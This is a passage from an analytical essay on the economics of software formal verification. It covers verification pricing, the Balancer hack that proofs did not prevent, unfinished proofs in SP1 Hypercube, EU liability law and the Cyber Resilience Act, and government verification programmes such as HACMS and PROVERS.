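Certora (2023) reported in its proposal that it had reviewed 51,289 lines of code in the previous 18 months and prevented 28 significant bugs. At that pace, $1.5 million a year comes to about $44 per line. That is much less than seL4's $362 per line, but it covers a mixture of reviews and proofs of selected properties, while seL4's figure covers a full proof.

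For the newer contract, Certora (2025) listed a price of $780,000 a year for each researcher or verification engineer and offered Aave a discount of about 32%. Even the discounted price, about $531,000, is nearly four times the seL4 rate. But only one of the 4.5 full-time positions is for a verification engineer. If AI replaced that engineer completely, the contract would cost about 22% less, similar to what free proofs would have saved at Roissy. The launch budget in Aave Labs' *[ARFC] Aave V4 Security Funding*, which the token holders approved almost unanimously, also includes proofs as one item among several.

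Their willingness to pay is an example of a high s in practice, although s is below 100% even here because the money at risk belongs mostly to depositors. The token holders who vote on the security budget lose fees and the value of their tokens if a theft drives customers away.

### When a proof doesn't prevent the loss

On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer, an exchange where users swap tokens through shared pools. Certora had proved properties of these pools in 2022. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains why the proofs did not prevent the attack.

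Balancer sometimes rounded an amount down when it should have rounded up, so a user paid slightly too little. If a user takes 1,000,000.9 units and pays for 1,000,000, the error hardly matters. If the user takes 9.9 and pays for 9, the discount is 9%. The attackers nearly emptied a pool, which made the rounding error large relative to the amounts traded, and then profited from it.

Certora had proved that users' balances never added up to more than the total supply of the pool's own tokens, and that nobody could create these tokens without adding assets to the pool. Both statements were true, and neither ruled out the theft. One missing property was very simple:

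```
b := swap a units of token A for token B
c := swap b units of token B for token A
guarantee:  c is at most a
```

For this failure, p was zero, so the proofs would not have been worth buying at any price. Proving the right property could have been well worth the money. If that had taken one engineer a month, it would have cost $65,000 at Certora's later list price. That would have been worth paying for anyone who bore the whole loss and expected the proof to lower the chance of such a theft by more than about 1 in 1,500.

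Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that the firm flagged the rounding problem in a related pool in 2021 but could not tell whether it was exploitable. When the firm reviewed the later pools in 2022, the library containing the error was out of scope, and an AI prover would not have changed that decision.

Other thefts may not involve the verified program. In April 2026, $292 million was stolen from KelpDAO after someone compromised the only outside signer that confirmed messages between two blockchains. According to Runtime Verification, the contract that released the money worked as its designers intended. A specification of the whole system might have exposed the reliance on one signer, but a proof about the contract's code would not have.

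Buyers also have to check that the theorems they paid for exist. Succinct Labs' SP1 Hypercube creates short cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly, so a blockchain can accept the result without rerunning the program. In October 2025 Succinct announced that the system's rules for 62 processor instructions had been verified in Lean against the official RISC-V definition. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) found complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62.

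Of the other 11 instructions, three had no theorem, and six had theorems that relied on unfinished proofs. Four of those six also compared the instruction with the wrong definition. One theorem had contradictory assumptions because of a copying mistake. The last theorem excluded some valid inputs, and a bug made the product crash on exactly those inputs. A standard test suite found the bug, and an audit with an AI agent found the contradiction and the wrong definitions. Gunton published the results on a site of the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the Ethereum blockchain and has a strong interest in whether such claims are true.

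### European law moves some of the loss

Most software makers can't lose $100 million of their own money overnight, but a court can make them pay for other people's losses. The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which member countries must apply from 9 December 2026, makes this easier. It counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it online. A person who suffers harm has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

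The directive covers only certain kinds of harm. The examples below assume that the software was defective and caused the damage.

| What happened | Does the directive provide compensation? |
|---|---|
| A medical device gives the wrong dose and injures a patient | Yes |
| An update deletes a family's photos, which an expert can recover for a fee | Yes, for the fee |
| The same update deletes a company's accounts | No |
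| A messaging app exposes private messages | Not for the loss of privacy itself |
| A trading program loses its user's money | No |

In the last three cases, other laws or a contract may still provide compensation, but contracts often favour the seller. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves the losses its AI agent causes to the client. The new rules therefore raise s much more for makers of medical devices and home appliances than for makers of business software.

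Where the directive does apply, a maker can't use its licence terms to exclude liability, and national law can't cap the amount. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the maker owes. After the sale, as long as the maker controls the software, it can still be liable for a defective update or for failing to provide a necessary security update. Claims generally expire after ten years, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear.

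The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a major update can make an old program count as a new product. Some countries will be late. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament.

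Separate liability rules for AI are less likely in the near future. The European Commission proposed some in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. In an October 2026 debate, Socialists and Greens called for new rules and the centre-right opposed them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Open-source software and the Cyber Resilience Act

The directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a product, an injured person can claim against the manufacturer but not against the volunteers who wrote it. For projects such as the 123 libraries, this puts part of the loss on companies that can afford verification. It doesn't specify how those companies should share the cost of verification, so each still has a reason to wait for another to pay.

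The Cyber Resilience Act works through regulators instead of compensation claims. It covers hardware and software with digital functions, from baby monitors to apps. Its first major duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists the reporting deadlines. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability must send a warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available, or within a month for other severe incidents.

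The main requirements of the act, as adopted in 2024, apply from 11 December 2027. They include designing products securely and handling vulnerabilities throughout a support period. The act does not cover volunteers who supply open-source software without commercial activity, and foundations that support such software have lighter duties than manufacturers.

The act does not require proofs, but a breach of its security requirements could make an injured person's case under the liability directive much easier. If a product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the maker shows otherwise.

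### Would a proof help in court?

The most valuable effect of a proof is that fewer people get hurt, so fewer sue. A proof helps less once someone has sued, because liability doesn't depend on carelessness and a manufacturer can't escape it by showing that it took care. The court asks whether the product was as safe as the public is entitled to expect. A heating controller could meet its specification and still be defective if the specification allowed it to switch off in freezing weather.

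A proof could still help with questions of fact. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove a defect or a causal link, the court can presume one that seems likely, and the manufacturer may then try to disprove it. If the manufacturer can show that its controller never sends the command that caused a fire, it has a strong argument that the fault lay elsewhere. The other side would ask whether the proof covered the version in use and its assumptions about the hardware held.

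Component suppliers may benefit more. A supplier isn't liable if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. Suppose a carmaker provides the formal specification for a braking component, and the supplier proves that its code meets that specification. If the specification is wrong, the supplier can use the proof to help show that the mistake was the carmaker's. This gives suppliers a reason to ask their customers for precise specifications and to keep a record of who approved them.

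Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. What the manufacturer knew doesn't matter. Cheap AI provers could weaken this defence, even for companies that don't use them. If a prover would have exposed the bug, it is hard to argue that nobody could have found it. Courts have yet to decide such a case. A company doesn't become liable merely because a competitor sells a better product, so the existence of one verified program would not make every unverified program defective.

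Proof records can also help the injured person. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. The evidence could include a list of properties the company tried and failed to prove. A company that abandoned a proof without fixing the problem might have to explain why.

### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the directive. Injured people rely mainly on state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Licence terms often limit what customers can recover, and product liability law usually excludes purely financial losses. For most American business software, the vendor's losses from a failure therefore depend largely on its contracts and on how many customers leave.

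In 2023 the Biden administration proposed a law that would make software makers liable for neglecting security but protect those that followed good development practices. Congress did not pass such a law during that administration. A proof would help a defendant more under this kind of law than under the EU's, because it would be evidence that the defendant had taken care.

### Governments as buyers

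A government can take into account losses that no single company would bear, such as the nationwide harm from an attack on a power grid. It can also lower C for later projects by paying for tools and processor models they can reuse. The main American example is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which DARPA started in 2012 to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. The teams rebuilt the software for a small quadcopter and then for larger vehicles, including Boeing's unpiloted helicopter, which ran seL4.

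HACMS showed that a verified kernel can contain an attack on a real aircraft, but specialists had written the kernel's proof. A later DARPA programme, PROVERS, addresses the shortage of specialists by funding tools that ordinary software developers can use in their normal work. These include tools for designing software that is easy to prove and for repairing proofs after changes. If the programme succeeds, it will lower the costs of specification and maintenance as well as proving.

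AI has made that goal more plausible. Category Labs now thinks people who don't specialise in proofs can use formal verification, provided they learn enough Rocq or Lean to judge whether a theorem means the right thing. But its own team has years of experience, as did the researchers behind xv6. In a convincing test, ordinary engineers would use AI provers to verify an unfamiliar component, and outside experts would then check their specifications for missing properties.

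Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched its Safeguarded AI programme with a budget of £59 million. The programme aims to let AI systems control things such as power grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. This requires a model of the physical system, a specification of what counts as safe, and a proof that the AI system's plan meets that specification. The guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the grid, and a grid is much harder to describe than a processor.

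Nonprofits, like public programmes, can pay for verification that no single user has enough reason to buy. The Ethereum Foundation's *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative* describes work the foundation is funding to verify cryptographic components that many Ethereum projects would share.

### Barriers that cheaper proofs leave in place

Some verified software already exists, but few people use it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified program for protecting internet connections that researchers developed over ten years. Its functions differ from those of OpenSSL, the standard choice, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to switch. The coding style of HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, made it harder for Firefox to adopt. AI could remove some of these obstacles by adapting the verified code to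 the existing interface. Verifying the libraries people already use, as Anthropic and Theorem did, avoids the problem.

The essay also estimates how large a program people could verify. It assumes that effort grows with the square of a program's size, so 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years even if AI made the work ten times faster. That now looks too pessimistic, because the two xv6 researchers needed at most about a sixteenth of seL4's human effort per line. Agents can also work on many separate components at once, and the square law does not apply to components that barely depend on one another.

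Some old programs are hard to verify even before anyone writes a specification, because proving anything about a program requires a precise definition of its language. Banks and governments still rely on COBOL, a language from 1959 that each vendor extended in its own way, and one attempt to define it in the 1990s covered only about 40% of the language. An AI system could draft a definition for each vendor's version. Someone would then have to compare the draft with how the vendor's compiler behaves, and the people who wrote many of these programs have retired.

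Proofs from different projects are also hard to combine. According to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, the field has dozens of incompatible formal models of C, of memory, of concurrency and of the intermediate code that compilers use. A company might buy a verified library from one supplier and a verified operating system from another, then discover that the two proofs make different assumptions about memory. Agents can translate proofs from Rocq to Lean, as they did for xv6, but a translation preserves the original assumptions, so somebody still has to reconcile them. Galois, which builds verification tools, wants researchers to converge on shared foundations and unify mature tools instead of inventing new ones.

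Organisations that run critical infrastructure are often the slowest to change their software, because they can't tolerate interruptions. Some hesitate to install even urgent security patches. A hospital replacing its software with a verified version has to test it with all its other systems, train its staff and plan for the day of the switch, and cheaper proofs don't reduce that work.
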